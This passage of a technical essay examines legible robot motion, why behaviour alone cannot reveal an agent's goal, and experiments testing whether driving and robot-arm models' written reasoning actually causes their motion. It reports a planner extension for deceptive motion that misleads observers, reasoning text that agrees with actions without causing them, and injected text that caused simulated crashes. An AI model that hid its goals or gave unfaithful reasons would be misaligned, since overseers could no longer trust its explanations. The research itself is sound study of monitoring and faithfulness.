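Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa (2013), in *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion*, used this contrast to separate two properties that roboticists had tended to treat as one. Motion is predictable if it matches what observers expect when they already know the goal. It is legible if it helps observers who don't know the goal to infer it. The straight path is more predictable than the detour but less legible. With a weight of 100, an observer who knows that the hand is going to the right-hand cup should consider the detour about one-seventh as probable as the straight path.

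Their legibility score averages the observer's confidence in the true goal G\* over the whole motion, which lasts from 0 to T, and gives more weight to the early part:

legibility = ∫ P(G\* | path up to time t) · f(t) dt / ∫ f(t) dt, for example with f(t) = T − t

At constant speed and a weight of 100, the straight path scores about 0.73 and the detour 0.85.

A robot that maximises this score can go wrong, because the formula compares only the goals on its list. If the hand went out to (1, 0.5), its path would be more than twice as long as necessary, yet the formula would rate the right-hand cup as almost certain to be the goal. Anyone at the table would think the robot was broken or after something else. Dragan and Srinivasa therefore limited how inefficient a legible path could be and trusted the formula only within that limit.

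The soup case has the same problem. An observer whose list contains only "fetch the soup" and "fetch the cream cheese" will be very confident that the robot is fetching the cream cheese. The observer assigns no probability to the arm clearing the cream cheese out of the way, because that goal isn't on the list.

### What people infer from robot motion

Dragan and Srinivasa compared the two kinds of motion with 432 people recruited online. Participants watched slowed-down videos in which a moving dot, a two-armed robot called HERB or a human reached for one of two objects standing close together. One group had to stop the video as soon as they knew the goal. A wrong guess scored zero, and a correct guess scored more the earlier it came. The mean score was 6.75 for legible motion and 5.73 for predictable motion, while random guessing would have averaged 2.5. The difference between the two kinds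 of motion was statistically significant (p = 0.019) but small, accounting for about 2% of the variation in scores.

The other group knew the goal, imagined the motion they expected and rated how well the video matched it. The straight path matched better for the dot and the human, which fits the theory, but not for HERB. When Dragan and Srinivasa asked five more people how they thought HERB would reach for the object, they got five different answers. One person expected it to move one joint at a time, and another expected it to grasp the bottle from above. People evidently share an idea of efficient movement for a human arm and for a dot, but not for an unfamiliar machine, and an observer with the wrong idea of C will draw the wrong conclusion from the path.

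In a second experiment on how far the exaggeration should go, 297 people watched a dot approach one of two goals on one of seven paths, with the cap on cost ranging from the minimum to 320 units. Scores rose until the cap reached 40 and then levelled off. In a follow-up, 90 people saw only the first half of a path. They were more confident and more often right with a cap of 40 than with the direct path or a cap of 320. With a cap of 320, they also believed more strongly that the dot was going to neither goal.

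In all these experiments, people had to name a goal. The benefit of legible motion is harder to find when people supervise a robot. In *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), 60 people each watched a real robot arm put 64 coloured shapes into holes, and pushed the arm to the correct hole when they thought it was going wrong. The arm moved legibly, predictably or in a way that hid its goal by first heading somewhere else. It was also either competent, with 75% of its planned motions ending in the correct hole, or incompetent, with 25%. Ten people saw each of the six combinations.

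Wang and colleagues expected legible motion to bring earlier corrections and better judgements of when the arm was about to fail, but they found no evidence for either. With the competent robot, people stepped in after an average of 13.6 seconds when the motion was legible and 13.5 seconds when it was predictable. The robot's record did affect people's judgements. They overlooked 11.3% of the incompetent robot's failures but only 2.8% of the competent one's, and they interrupted 2.0% of the incompetent robot's correct motions but 9.8% of the competent one's. Wang and colleagues suggest that people hold a competent robot to a high standard and give an incompetent one the benefit of the doubt.

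With ten people per combination, the study could easily have missed a modest effect. The task may also explain the result, because in half of the failures the arm was aiming at a spot on the workbench near the correct hole, and exaggerating a motion does little to distinguish targets that close together. More strikingly, people corrected the robot late. When they intervened with the competent robot, only 14% to 16% of the planned path remained on average for predictable and legible motion. With the incompetent robot, about 4% to 5% remained. They were this late even though they knew which hole was correct, were watching for errors and believed that they would earn more if the robot succeeded.

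Wang, Wang and Fitzgerald (2026) found in *Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing* that a robot can infer more quickly where a person is trying to steer it if it also considers when the person stepped in.

Legible motion seems to do more good when people and robots work together. In *Legible Robot Motion Planning*, Dragan (2015) reports that predictable and legible motion improved performance in a physical task that people shared with a robot, and made them trust the robot more. The thesis also extends the mathematics to deception, since a planner that can raise an observer's confidence in the true goal can also keep that confidence low or raise it for a false goal. In *Controlling Intent Expressiveness in Robot Motion with Diffusion Models*, Shi, Grislain and colleagues (2025) trained a system that produces reaching motions anywhere on a scale from very legible to deliberately ambiguous,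 though they tested it only in simulation and without human observers. Designers can therefore partly choose how much a motion reveals. The formula assumes that the robot is only trying to be efficient, so a motion that is easy to read could still mislead an observer.

### When the agent may be irrational or mistaken

The two-cups formula treats every departure from the shortest path as random. Real agents also depart from that path systematically because they have false beliefs or plan badly.

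*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2016) gives the example of Alice, who sets off by the shortest route to a vegetarian café, passes a doughnut shop on the way and ends up eating there. Neither preference alone explains her route, since another branch of the doughnut shop was closer to where she started, and she stopped before reaching the café. Her route makes sense if she prefers the café but gives in to temptation when she is near the doughnut shop, and did not foresee that she would. Evans and colleagues built this weakness into a model of how people plan and used it to infer the preference and the weakness together. In one test, the agent chose doughnuts on two occasions out of three. The model still assigned a probability of 0.59 to a preference for the café, while a version without the weakness inferred a preference for doughnuts.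 The preference inferred from the same three walks therefore depended on which mistakes the model allowed for.

Evans and colleagues could make this inference only because they had specified in advance what kinds of mistakes an agent might make. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, ask what happens without such a specification. They study inverse reinforcement learning, which means inferring from behaviour the reward function that an agent is pursuing. The reward function R gives a number to each action in each situation. The behaviour is a policy π, a rule for what the agent does in every situation. A planner *p* turns a reward function into a policy, and it includes all of the agent's skill, biases and mistakes. A planner and a reward function together explain the policy if *p*(R) = π.

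Their first theorem is that for every policy π and every reward function, some planner produces π when given that reward function. One such planner ignores the reward function and always returns π, which proves the theorem. Any behaviour is therefore compatible with any goal.

A robot arm that always lands ten centimetres to the left of the soup may be trying to reach the soup and misjudging positions by ten centimetres, or it may be trying to reach the spot ten centimetres to the left of the soup and aiming perfectly. Both pairs of planner and reward function produce the same motion on every table, wherever the soup is.

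### Why simplicity doesn't help

When several theories fit the same data, scientists usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann formalise this preference with Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces an object. They then construct three explanations that are absurd as accounts of a human being but need only a very short program once the policy is known.

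| Reward function | Planner | What the pair says about the agent |
|---|---|---|
| 0 for everything | Returns π whatever the reward function | It has no goal and acts from fixed habit |
| 1 for whatever π does in each situation, 0 for anything else | Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | Everything it does is exactly what it is after |
| −1 for whatever π does, 0 for anything else | Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | It always does the worst thing by its own standard |

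The argument that these "degenerate" pairs are about as simple as possible has two steps. Anybody who has a correct pair can get the policy from it by applying the planner to the reward function, so the policy can't be much more complex than the simplest correct pair. And anybody who has the policy can build each degenerate pair from it with a few more lines of code. Writing K for complexity and *c* for a small constant,

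K(degenerate pair) ≤ K(any pair that explains π) + c

A preference for simplicity therefore can't rule out the degenerate pairs. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture, based on qualitative arguments, that it even favours these pairs over the explanation a sensible person would give. They argue that a sensible explanation of human behaviour has to identify which actions are mistakes and how large each mistake is, for example how far an irrelevant number shifts the price somebody will pay for chocolate. Those judgements vary between cultures, and even within one person, so the policy alone doesn't contain them.

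Another of their results does not depend on a conjecture. If we reverse the sign of the reward function in the sensible pair, and use a planner that reverses it again before planning, the policy stays the same and the program is hardly longer. An agent that competently pursues the soup is therefore about as simple an explanation of the motions as one that tries to avoid the soup but makes the wrong choice every time.

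The constant *c* is a weak point, because complexity depends on the programming language. One could invent a language in which the program for the sensible pair is a single character and every other pair needs an enormously long program. Armstrong and Mindermann rule out such languages by requiring that a few basic operations, such as changing a sign or picking the largest number, have short programs. This seems fair, and a language chosen to give the answer one wanted would be hard to defend.

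For some robots, the conjecture is probably false. Engineers may have written an arm's planner and cost function by hand in a few hundred lines, and those lines may be close to the shortest description of what the arm does. The sensible explanation would then be as simple as the degenerate ones, but simplicity still wouldn't favor it over them or over its own reversal.

### What an engineer can add

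Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem assumes an observer who already knows what the agent would do in every situation. All the rival pairs of goal and planner imply the same behavior, so the theorem doesn't prevent the observer from predicting where a gripper will go. The observer needs to separate goal from planner for purposes such as deciding whether a miss is an error that somebody should repair, judging whether a sentence about the robot's purpose is true, or building a machine that acts on the inferred goal. An agent that knows nothing about the true reward function can't choose a policy that is safe under every possible one. Under at least one reward function, it will do at least half as badly as the worst possible case.

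Their remedy is to add assumptions about the planner or the reward function that can't be learned from observation, which they call normative assumptions. One example is the two-cups formula's assumption that the hand moves efficiently apart from random variation. People constantly make such assumptions about each other and mostly agree on them, so they don't seriously doubt that a friend reaching for the soup wants it.

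Engineers can have better grounds for their assumptions about a robot than people have for their assumptions about each other. In a conventional robot arm, one piece of software receives a target and another computes a path to it, so the code separates the goal from the planner. An engineer can read the cost function in the code and estimate the weight *w* from a few hundred recorded reaches. Inferring this kind of arm's goal from half a path is then an ordinary statistical problem. The answer can still be uncertain if two cups stand close together, but the purpose of the arm's software is not in doubt.

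A vision-language-action model has no such division. It learned by imitation, and no component has to hold the target. Of the degenerate explanations, the one with no goal and a fixed habit is then no longer absurd, and may even be a fair description of a network that has learned a reach by rote. The second, in which every action is rewarded for being the one the policy takes, resembles the score used in imitation training, which rewards a match with the recorded action. (The resemblance is only to the training score. A network need not pursue the quantity that its training increased.)

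The training data do justify a weaker assumption. The demonstrators were competent and were trying to put the soup in the basket, so motions copied from them will tend to serve that purpose in similar scenes. This assumption is least reliable when the scene has changed, for instance when the useful object has moved from its place in training. Those are also the scenes in which an observer most wants to know what the robot is doing.

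Watching the robot in more settings helps with this problem. Armstrong and Mindermann summarise a 2016 result by Kareem Amin and Satinder Singh, who distinguished two sources of ambiguity in inverse reinforcement learning. The first, which is harmless, is that multiplying all rewards by two or adding a constant to them doesn't change which behaviour is best. The second is that several goals may lead to the same behaviour in the settings the observer saw. Observing an optimal agent in a wide enough range of settings removes this second ambiguity.

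This method works far better with robots than with people, because an engineer can repeatedly return a robot to the same starting state and move one object at a time. In the soup case, the engineer could swap the two packages. If the gripper goes to the cream cheese in its new position, the model is probably confusing the packages. If the gripper goes to the old position and takes the soup now there, the model is probably repeating a movement from training. A third run, with nothing in front of the soup, would test whether the arm had been clearing a path to it. Together, the three runs might distinguish between these explanations, which a single video of the original grasp could not do.

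The result holds for optimal agents, however. Watching the arm that misses to the left in any number of settings wouldn't show why it misses, because both explanations predict the same behaviour in every setting. Adjusting the arm wouldn't show this either. If an engineer shifts the camera's coordinates by ten centimetres and the gripper then closes on the soup, either the shift has cancelled an error in the camera, or it has introduced an error that makes an arm aiming beside the soup hit it by accident.

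To decide which goal is behind a motion, the engineer has to look inside the robot. Armstrong and Mindermann illustrate this with a poker player who has a very strong hand and calls her opponent's bet. She may want his money, or she may want to please him by losing. They write a short program for each possibility. In the first, she estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above one half. In the second, she estimates that chance from her opponent's confident manner and calls if it is below one half. Both programs call on this hand, but anybody who reads them can see which player wants the money.

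The equivalent for the arm is to put the can at a position measured with a ruler and check the coordinate from the camera software. If the coordinate is ten centimetres off, the arm has a faulty camera and is aiming at the soup. If it is correct, the offset comes from somewhere else, perhaps from the target itself. The check works because the software's programmers know that this number is meant to be the can's position. Armstrong and Mindermann make the same reservation about their poker programs, since the conclusion depends on a variable with a name like "probability of winning" actually representing that probability. The internal numbers of a vision-language-action model are not labelled, so an engineer can't simply read off the can's position and would first need a research project to establish which numbers represent it.

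### What a stated goal adds

A reasoning VLA does name a goal in words, in its sentence about the soup. This seems to remove most of the difficulty, because the observer can concentrate on that goal instead of considering every goal that might explain the motion.

How much it removes depends on how the observer uses the sentence. One way is to put it into the formula as prior knowledge. Suppose the robot at the table with two cups has written that it will take the right-hand cup, and the observer considers such statements 90% reliable. The hand then moves halfway along the straight line to the left-hand cup. The formula still gives the right-hand cup a probability of 0.88 with a weight of 10, and 0.56 with a weight of 100, because the observer's trust in the sentence outweighs the motion that was supposed to test it. To verify the reasoning, the observer should start with equal probabilities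 for the two cups, so that only the path affects the result. Halfway along, the left-hand cup is then about 1.2 times as likely as the right-hand one with a weight of 10, and about 7 times as likely with a weight of 100.

The first theorem also applies to stated goals. Since some planner connects any goal with any motion, no motion contradicts a stated goal by itself. A gripper that closes on the cream cheese contradicts "pick up the soup" only on the assumption that the arm can tell the packages apart and can reach the one it is aiming for. For a human stranger, this assumption would be a guess. For a robot, the operator can look at how often the same model has taken the right package in similar scenes. After 98 correct grasps in 100, a wrong one casts real doubt on the sentence, or shows that something unusual happened. After 60 in 100, it mostly shows that the arm is clumsy. (Counting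 grasps as correct means comparing them with the instruction, so the operator is still assuming that the robot's task is the one it was given. That is a normative assumption too, though few operators would hesitate to make it.)

Armstrong and Mindermann doubt that people's own accounts of their values could settle what those values are, because the accounts change with details as trivial as the order of the questions. A driving model's explanations can be just as unstable, and Alpamayo-R1's often change with a new random seed. This does little harm when the explanations all name the same manoeuvre, but when they give different goals for the same motion, at most one can be the goal behind it, and the motion may fit them all.

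## Can motion match the stated reasons without being caused by them?

If a car's model writes "slow down for the red light" and the car then slows down, the car passes any test that compares the words with the motion. But the sentence may not have caused the braking, because the image of the red light could have led to the sentence and the braking separately.

### Two cars that behave identically

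Suppose two cars each have a model that writes "stop" at a red light and "go" at a green one. In both cars, the image determines the text. In the text-driven car, the text alone then determines whether the car brakes, while in the image-driven car, the image determines this separately. The image in the second car is therefore a common cause of the text and the motion, just as falling air pressure causes both a dropping barometer and a storm.

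| Light | Text | Text-driven car | Image-driven car |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | "Stop" (the model's own) | Brakes | Brakes |
| Green | "Go" (the model's own) | Drives | Drives |
| Red | "Go" (put in by an engineer) | Drives | Brakes |
| Green | "Stop" (put in by an engineer) | Brakes | Drives |

Only the first two rows occur on the road, and in those rows both cars' actions always match their text. Watching for longer wouldn't help, because p(c, a | x) is the same for both cars in every scene. To tell the cars apart, someone has to give the model a text it would not have written in that scene.

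Mistakes in the text can sometimes show that it isn't controlling the motion. If the model writes "go" at a red light and the car brakes anyway, the text did not control the brakes on that occasion. But if the car drives through the light, the observer learns much less. The car may have followed the text, or a part of the network that feeds both the text and the motion may have misread the light, making both wrong.

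### Why consistency is necessary but not sufficient

Foutter and colleagues state the argument formally. With c₁ for the scene description, c₂ for the justification and c₃ for the decision, their chain for a faithful model is:

p(c₁, c₂, c₃, a | x) = p(c₁ | x) · p(c₂ | c₁) · p(c₃ | c₂) · p(a | c₃)

The last factor doesn't contain *x*, so the images can affect the action only through the text, as in the text-driven car.

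They then define a check that needs only observed outputs. For two items *u* and *v*, let R(u, v) be 1 if *v* fits *u* and 0 if it doesn't. An output passes if F = 1, where

F = R(x, c₁) · R(c₁, c₂) · R(c₂, c₃) · R(c₃, a) · R(c₂, a)

The first factor tests grounding, and the last two compare the action with the decision and with the justification. The paper's proposition is that if a model is faithful in the sense above, and whoever judges the pairs never makes a mistake, then the expected value of F is 1. Since F can only be 0 or 1, every output then passes.

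The proof considers each pair in turn. A faithful model generates each item from the one before it, so neighbouring items fit each other. The justification and the action are not neighbours, but the justification can influence the action only through the decision, so anything they share must have come through the decision. All five factors are therefore 1, and so is their product.

One genuine mismatch is therefore enough to refute faithfulness in this sense, but the absence of mismatches doesn't prove it. For example, the image-driven car's text is true, its motion fits the text, and F is always 1, yet the text has no effect on the brakes.

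In practice, a mismatch rules out less than the proposition suggests, partly because real judges make mistakes. The definition is also so strict that no useful driving model could meet it, because a trajectory has to get most of its detail from the images. A model may take its manoeuvre largely from the text but depart from the text when the images point strongly the other way. Such a departure shows that the text didn't fully control the motion, but the text may still have influenced it. Uber's researchers found a model whose text had a large influence even though its motion often didn't match the text.

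### Agreement in VLADriveBench

Nguyen and colleagues at Uber AV Labs used CARLA, a driving simulator, to measure agreement and influence in the same three models, ORION, Alpamayo-R1 and Alpamayo 1.5. To measure agreement, they built roads with a single feature that mattered, such as a pedestrian or a traffic light, and ran each model three times on each road. They had three language models label the action stated in each text, and took a vote. A person who labelled 200 of the texts almost always agreed with the vote.

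The table gives the percentage of road, counted in one-metre stretches, on which text and motion were compatible.

| Scene | ORION, 10–20 m away | ORION, under 10 m | Alpamayo 1.5, 10–20 m away | Alpamayo 1.5, under 10 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian in the lane | 82 | 79 | 99 | 100 |
| Pedestrian crossing | 94 | 92 | 56 | 47 |
| Stopped car in the lane | 92 | 90 | 13 | too few cases |
| Red light | 83 | 77 | 67 | 96 |
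| Green light | 84 | 88 | 55 | 50 |
| Stop sign | 74 | 76 | 100 | 95 |

ORION scored at least 74% in every scene, while Alpamayo 1.5 did very well in some scenes and badly in others. Nguyen and colleagues attribute the low scores to timing. The Alpamayo models braked early and were already crawling well before the obstacle, but the reasoning they generated was still to slow down.

The way they measured motion may have added to the gap. At speeds between 2 and 4 m/s, they classified Alpamayo 1.5's motion as "maintain" in 2,124 of 2,125 cases, regardless of its text. Motion counted clearly as accelerating only if the controller's target speed for the next step was more than 10% above the current speed. If a step is a tenth of a second, a car travelling at 3 m/s would need a brisk acceleration of more than 3 m/s². ORION ran with a different controller, so the two models' scores may not be comparable.

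### Replacing the text

To measure the text's influence, Nguyen and colleagues replaced the text and kept everything else fixed, including the random numbers. For Alpamayo, they replaced the model's sentence with a new one and ran the network over it, so the trajectory decoder received the same internal features as if the model had written the new sentence itself. For ORION, they replaced all three answers, which covered the scene, the important objects and the driving decision.

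Replacing a model's text could change its trajectory even if the new words had no effect. As a control, the researchers removed each model's own text and reinserted it the same way. The Alpamayo models' trajectories didn't change in 22 runs. ORION's changed by less than 2 mm at three seconds, probably because of rounding in the graphics processor. Any larger shift after a replacement must therefore come from the new words.

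They then gave ORION various texts for a scene with an empty city street and a green light. The last column shows how much each text changed the distance the car planned to travel in three seconds, compared with ORION's own text.

| Replacement text | Action stated in the text | Change in planned distance |
|---|---|---|
| A pedestrian is blocking the lane | Slow down and stop | +0.19 m |
| The light is red | Slow down and stop | +0.22 m |
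| A car is ahead in the distance | Keep speed | +0.22 m |
| ORION's own text from a moment when it braked | Keep speed | −0.43 m |
| The same words in random order | None | −0.42 m |
| The word "depicts", repeated to the same length | None | −0.82 m |

Texts that called for a stop made the car plan to go farther. When the simulator carried out these plans, the pedestrian text raised the average speed from 6.5 to 8.2 m/s. The text that made ORION brake had recommended maintaining speed, and scrambling its words did not change the effect. Repeating a single word instead had nearly twice the effect. Three repetitions lengthened the plan by 0.23 m, while 150 shortened it by 3.7 m.

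The first three texts in the table open with the same description of the street, apart from the colour of the light. They had almost the same effect, although two called for a stop and one did not. This fits another test, in which Nguyen and colleagues varied the parts of the braking text separately. Changing the scene description altered the text's effect on the trajectory, while changing the objects or the driving decision often made no difference.

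ORION's text plainly affects the trajectory, so Nguyen and colleagues aren't quite right to call it "epiphenomenal", a philosophers' word for a by-product with no effects of its own. But the effect comes from accidental properties such as length and particular words, and the text's meaning seems to play no part. The high agreement between ORION's text and trajectory must then have another source. They attribute it to the text and the trajectory responding independently to the same images, as in the image-driven car.

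### Text that makes a car brake

The same experiment gave a very different result for Alpamayo 1.5. Replacing its text on the empty street with "Stop for the pedestrian in the lane because it is blocking the lane" shortened the distance it planned to cover in two seconds by 0.35 m on average. A similar sentence about a stationary car shortened it by 0.39 m, and a sentence about accelerating on a clear road lengthened it by 0.08 m.

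These shifts grew when the simulator carried out each plan and the model planned again from the new position. After 5.9 seconds, the car with the stationary-car sentence had travelled 20.1 m less than it did with its own text, and the car with the pedestrian sentence 14.9 m less. The acceleration sentence made no detectable difference in this test. (Putting back the model's own text produced a difference of 0.6 m, which could be chance.)

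On a second empty route, through a residential area, Alpamayo 1.5 got stuck in all four trials while it wrote about speed bumps and animals that weren't there. An observer couldn't have known whether the text was stopping the car or whether the model had misread the images, causing both the text and the stop. When Nguyen and colleagues replaced the text with the acceleration sentence, the car finished the route in every trial, so changing the text was enough to get it moving.

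Alpamayo-R1 responded in the same directions but more weakly. The two braking sentences shortened its plans by 4 and 7 cm. Nguyen and colleagues attribute Alpamayo 1.5's stronger response to the reinforcement learning used to align its words with its actions. But Alpamayo 1.5 also has a stronger base model and more training data, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning.

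Close to a crossing pedestrian, ORION's motion agreed with its text on 92% of the road, though the meaning of the text had no detectable influence on the motion. Alpamayo 1.5 scored only 47%, though sentences about pedestrians made it brake. If each model were typical of its kind, a match in that scene would be about twice as likely from a model whose text doesn't influence its motion, so a match would be evidence against a connection between the two. Two models are far too few for such an estimate, but they do show that agreement can be higher in a model whose text has less influence on its motion.

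### "The road is clear"

Nguyen and colleagues also tested what happens when there is a real obstacle but the text says the road is clear. At every step, they gave Alpamayo 1.5 this text, which also said that the car should accelerate. They ran each condition four times. With the model's own text, the car always stopped for the obstacle.

| Obstacle | Crashes with the "road is clear" text |
|---|---|
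| Pedestrian near the kerb | 4 of 4 |
| Pedestrian in the middle of the lane | 3 of 4 |
| Stopped car filling the lane | 0 of 4 |

They conclude that text can override the images when an obstacle is visually faint, but not when it is prominent. A difference of one crash is too small to show whether the pedestrian's position matters. The evidence for a difference between pedestrians and the car is stronger. There were crashes in seven of the eight pedestrian trials and none of the four car trials, which would happen by chance about once in a hundred times. Visibility is a plausible explanation, but a car and a pedestrian also differ in other ways, including how often each stood still in front of a vehicle in the training data.

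The scene with the stopped car also shows a limit of the replacement method. The images alone were enough to make the vehicle stop, whatever the text contained. A tester who used only that scene would have concluded that Alpamayo 1.5 ignores its text. A failed intervention is informative only if the images leave the decision open, so a fair test needs such scenes.

An engineer might reasonably prefer that ORION's text has little effect on its driving, since a false statement that the road is clear would be less likely to cause a crash. Nguyen and colleagues describe this as a trade-off. Text that guides a car explains the car's behaviour, but errors in the text also affect how it drives.

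How strongly the text guides Alpamayo 1.5 on a real road is unknown. The Alpamayo models learned from recordings of real driving, but licensing restrictions kept Nguyen and colleagues from testing them on such data. CARLA's images were unfamiliar to these models, which probably weakened the influence of vision and left more room for the text. Nguyen and colleagues therefore treat the sizes of the effects as upper bounds, but expect their directions to hold. ORION had been trained on CARLA data, so the two models weren't tested on equal terms, and unfamiliar images can't explain why scrambled words worked as well as a sentence in ORION.

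### Which words matter to a robot arm

Robot arms allow a finer test, because engineers can change one kind of word at a time and count how often the task still succeeds. Most of this work uses DeepThinkVLA, which writes a plan and then outputs ten movements at once. Yin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *DeepThinkVLA*, report that text learned by imitation alone did not make the arm more robust. When they changed the effects of its actions, its success rate fell by 32.0 percentage points with this text and 31.6 points without it. They therefore added reinforcement learning that rewarded the whole sequence of text and actions for completing the task.

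*Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions* tested which properties of the robot's written reasoning affect its movements, using 40 simulated tabletop tasks with 2,400 attempts per condition. Putting wrong object names in the text lowered the success rate from 95.4% to 87.0%. Shuffling the sentences made no measurable difference. Reversing every direction word, so that "left" became "right" and "open" became "close", also made no measurable difference, apparently because the arm gets its directions from the camera.

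Wrong names lowered performance most, by 19.3 points, in a group of ten tasks that all take place in the same scene. The robot cannot tell from a picture of that scene whether it should open the drawer or turn on the stove, so it has to get the goal from language. In the other three groups of tasks, the picture shows more of the goal, and wrong names lowered performance by only 3 to 6 points. As with the pedestrian and the stopped car, the text had more influence where the images left more doubt about what to do.

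A condition with meaningless filler is harder to interpret because the paper describes it in two conflicting ways. According to the main account, filler replaced the whole text and success hardly changed, which would mean that the arm doesn't need object names and that wrong ones merely mislead it. According to a later appendix, filler was added and the names stayed in place. If so, we can infer little from the result about whether the arm needs them.

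A fall in success also doesn't show what the arm did instead, but recordings of five attempts to turn on a stove do. In each, the text named another object wherever it should have said "stove". In three attempts the named object was not in the scene, and the arm turned on the stove anyway. In the other two the text named cream cheese, which was in the scene, and the arm went for the cream cheese and failed. Five attempts at one task can only suggest a pattern, but this one looks like an effect of the text's meaning, unlike anything in ORION.

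The same paper crosses the reasoning text with the instruction in the ten tasks that share a scene.

| Object names in the instruction | Object names in the reasoning text | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | Correct | 97.3% |
| Correct | Wrong | 76.5% |
| Wrong | Correct | 59.3% |
| Wrong | Written by the model from the wrong instruction | 11.5% |

The researchers had predicted in writing that correct reasoning text would almost completely make up for a wrong instruction, leaving success 5 to 15 points below normal. It was 38 points below. Either the instruction also affects the movements without going through the reasoning text, or the contradiction between the two texts itself lowers success. If the first explanation is right, DeepThinkVLA falls between the text-driven car and the image-driven car, because its movements depend only partly on the reasoning text.

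*When Reasoning Helps Action* found less influence in the same model. When its researchers altered claims about what the gripper was holding, which object was which, where things were and what to do next, the action never moved in the intended direction. The two papers may be compatible if the scenes in those tests mostly determined the goal. The first paper's control was much less clean than Nguyen and colleagues'. Putting the model's own text back changed the action by up to 0.024, compared with 0.126 for wrong names, and the researchers checked this at only one moment of one task.

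### Cutting the text short

Replacement requires someone to write alternative texts. Duan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Fast ECoT*, used a simpler measure for a robot-arm model that writes its reasoning in a fixed series of steps, including the task, a plan, the current subtask, the next move and the visible objects. They stop the model after step *i* and make it act immediately. If Aᵢ is the resulting action and A the action after the full text, then

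AFᵢ = ‖Aᵢ − A‖₁

This "action faithfulness" is the sum of the absolute differences between the two actions. A large value means the action depended on the steps the model didn't get to write.

Over 1,000 time steps in simulation, the score was notably low when the model wrote no reasoning. Its action was close to the one it took after the full text. Duan and colleagues point out that their model was built on OpenVLA, which acts without writing anything first, and may have kept that ability. But the result still raises a problem for the measure, because if the text largely determined the action, removing all of it should change the action most. Interrupting the text may also change the action simply because the interrupted text is an unfamiliar input.

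Another problem with the score is that it ignores the direction of the change. ORION would do well on such a measure because its trajectory shifts a great deal with the length of its text. Truncation can show that text affects motion, but testing whether the text's meaning affects motion requires predicting which way a particular sentence should move the robot and then checking whether it moves that way.

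Attention weights are even weaker evidence. Networks of this kind assign them to parts of their input, so an engineer can see how much weight the component that generates movement gives to the text. *ARC* (2026) used these weights to look for a shortcut in which a model learns to write the expected text while still predicting its actions from vision. The paper treats the weights as a diagnostic, not as proof of causal dependence. That caution seems right, since a component could give the text a lot of weight but extract only its length.

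### When text and path change together

In "Lost in Fog", Priyadershi and Frtunikj found that damaging the camera images shifted Alpamayo-R1's planned trajectory by an average of 21.8 m when the text also changed, and by 4.1 m when the text stayed the same. These figures seem to be the square root of the sum of the squared displacements of all 64 points. If so, a typical point moved about 2.7 m in the first case and 0.5 m in the second.

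The researchers changed the images but didn't control what the model wrote, so the experiment doesn't distinguish between the two structures. In the text-driven car, fog would change the text, which would change the path. In the image-driven car, thicker fog would be more likely to change both the text and the path. Either way, large changes in the path would tend to accompany changes in the text.

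Priyadershi and Frtunikj also report a correlation of 0.99 between how often the text changed and how far the path moved across the eight kinds of image damage. For individual pairs of runs, the correlation is 0.53. The higher figure is no better as evidence of causation, because averaging over nearly 2,000 clips removes most of the differences between scenes and leaves mainly the severity of the damage, which causes both the text and the path to change.

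Random number generation may also link the text to the trajectory, despite the reset seeds. Alpamayo-R1 uses random numbers first to choose its words and then to start its trajectory. If both come from the same sequence, a text that is one word longer will use up more numbers, and the trajectory will start from different noise. The path could then shift whenever the length of the text changed, even if the decoder ignored the text. Nguyen and colleagues fixed the random numbers and checked that restoring the original text left the trajectory unchanged.

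To find out whether the text determines the robot's path, an engineer could give the model the clear images with the text it wrote in the fog, and the foggy images with the text it wrote in clear weather. If the path followed the text, the text would be the cause.

Priyadershi and Frtunikj ran one comparison that changed the text directly, limiting the model to a single word-piece so that it couldn't write an explanation. When the model could write one, its planned path was on average 11.8% closer to the one the driver took. They acknowledge that the limit also changes how much the model writes before it acts, and that stronger evidence would need a control such as dummy text of equal length. Even with that control, better driving would only show that the text is useful. Foutter and colleagues distinguish reasoning that improves performance from reasoning that reflects how the model chose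 its action, and a model can have either without the other. For example, *Where Do Embodied Decisions Come From?* (2026) reports interventions showing that text strongly influenced decisions when it lay on the path to the action, yet writing text first made some of the stronger models perform worse.

The correlation in the fog can still warn an operator that the plan has become unreliable, whether or not the text caused the change. But an engineer who wants to correct the car by editing its text needs to know whether the text was the cause.

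### Who can find out

Replacing the sentence also has a weakness, because the new one is often something the model would never have written in that scene. Engineers can reduce this problem by running the model many times on the same inputs with different random numbers. In some runs it will write "nudge left" and in others "slow down". Since the images are identical, the scene can't explain why the motion differs between the two groups. If the trajectory's random numbers are independent of the text's, any systematic difference must come from the text. This works only in scenes where the model writes different manoeuvres in different runs, and only for someone who can run the model, because a camera on a real road never delivers exactly the same images twice.

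A car's log and a recording of its motion can refute the claim that the car does what its model writes. If the model writes that the car will stop and the car accelerates, the claim is false on that occasion, whatever happened inside the network. But no number of these records can establish why the car acted as it did, because they contain only the texts the model wrote for scenes it was actually in.

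Nguyen and colleagues could go further because the developers of ORION and Alpamayo have published the models' weights, the learned numbers that determine their behaviour. With these, the researchers at Uber could test other companies' models word by word. But they had no licence to use suitable driving data, so they can't say how strongly the text would guide Alpamayo 1.5 in real traffic. An accident investigator who has neither the weights nor the data can check only whether the log and the motion agree.

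## Does training words and motion to agree make the words more reliable?

A program can compare a stated manoeuvre with a planned trajectory many thousands of times without human review, so developers can also use the comparison to train a model. In reinforcement learning, a model produces outputs, a program scores them, and training makes high-scoring outputs more likely. If the score rewards agreement between words and motion, the two will probably agree more often. It is less clear whether the words will then reveal more about why the car moves as it does.

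### The reward in Alpamayo-R1

NVIDIA's developers first trained Alpamayo-R1 by imitation and then by reinforcement learning. For each scene, the model writes several texts, each followed by its own trajectory. Every pair of text and trajectory *i* receives a reward rᵢ, and the training algorithm subtracts the group's average reward r̄ from it:

advantage of pair *i* = rᵢ − r̄

Training makes pairs with a positive advantage more probable and pairs with a negative advantage less probable. A penalty keeps the model from drifting too far from its imitation-trained version.

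*Alpamayo-R1* describes how a program decides whether a pair agrees:

1. It converts the trajectory into a sequence of basic movements, such as "gentle decelerate", "stop" or "steer left".
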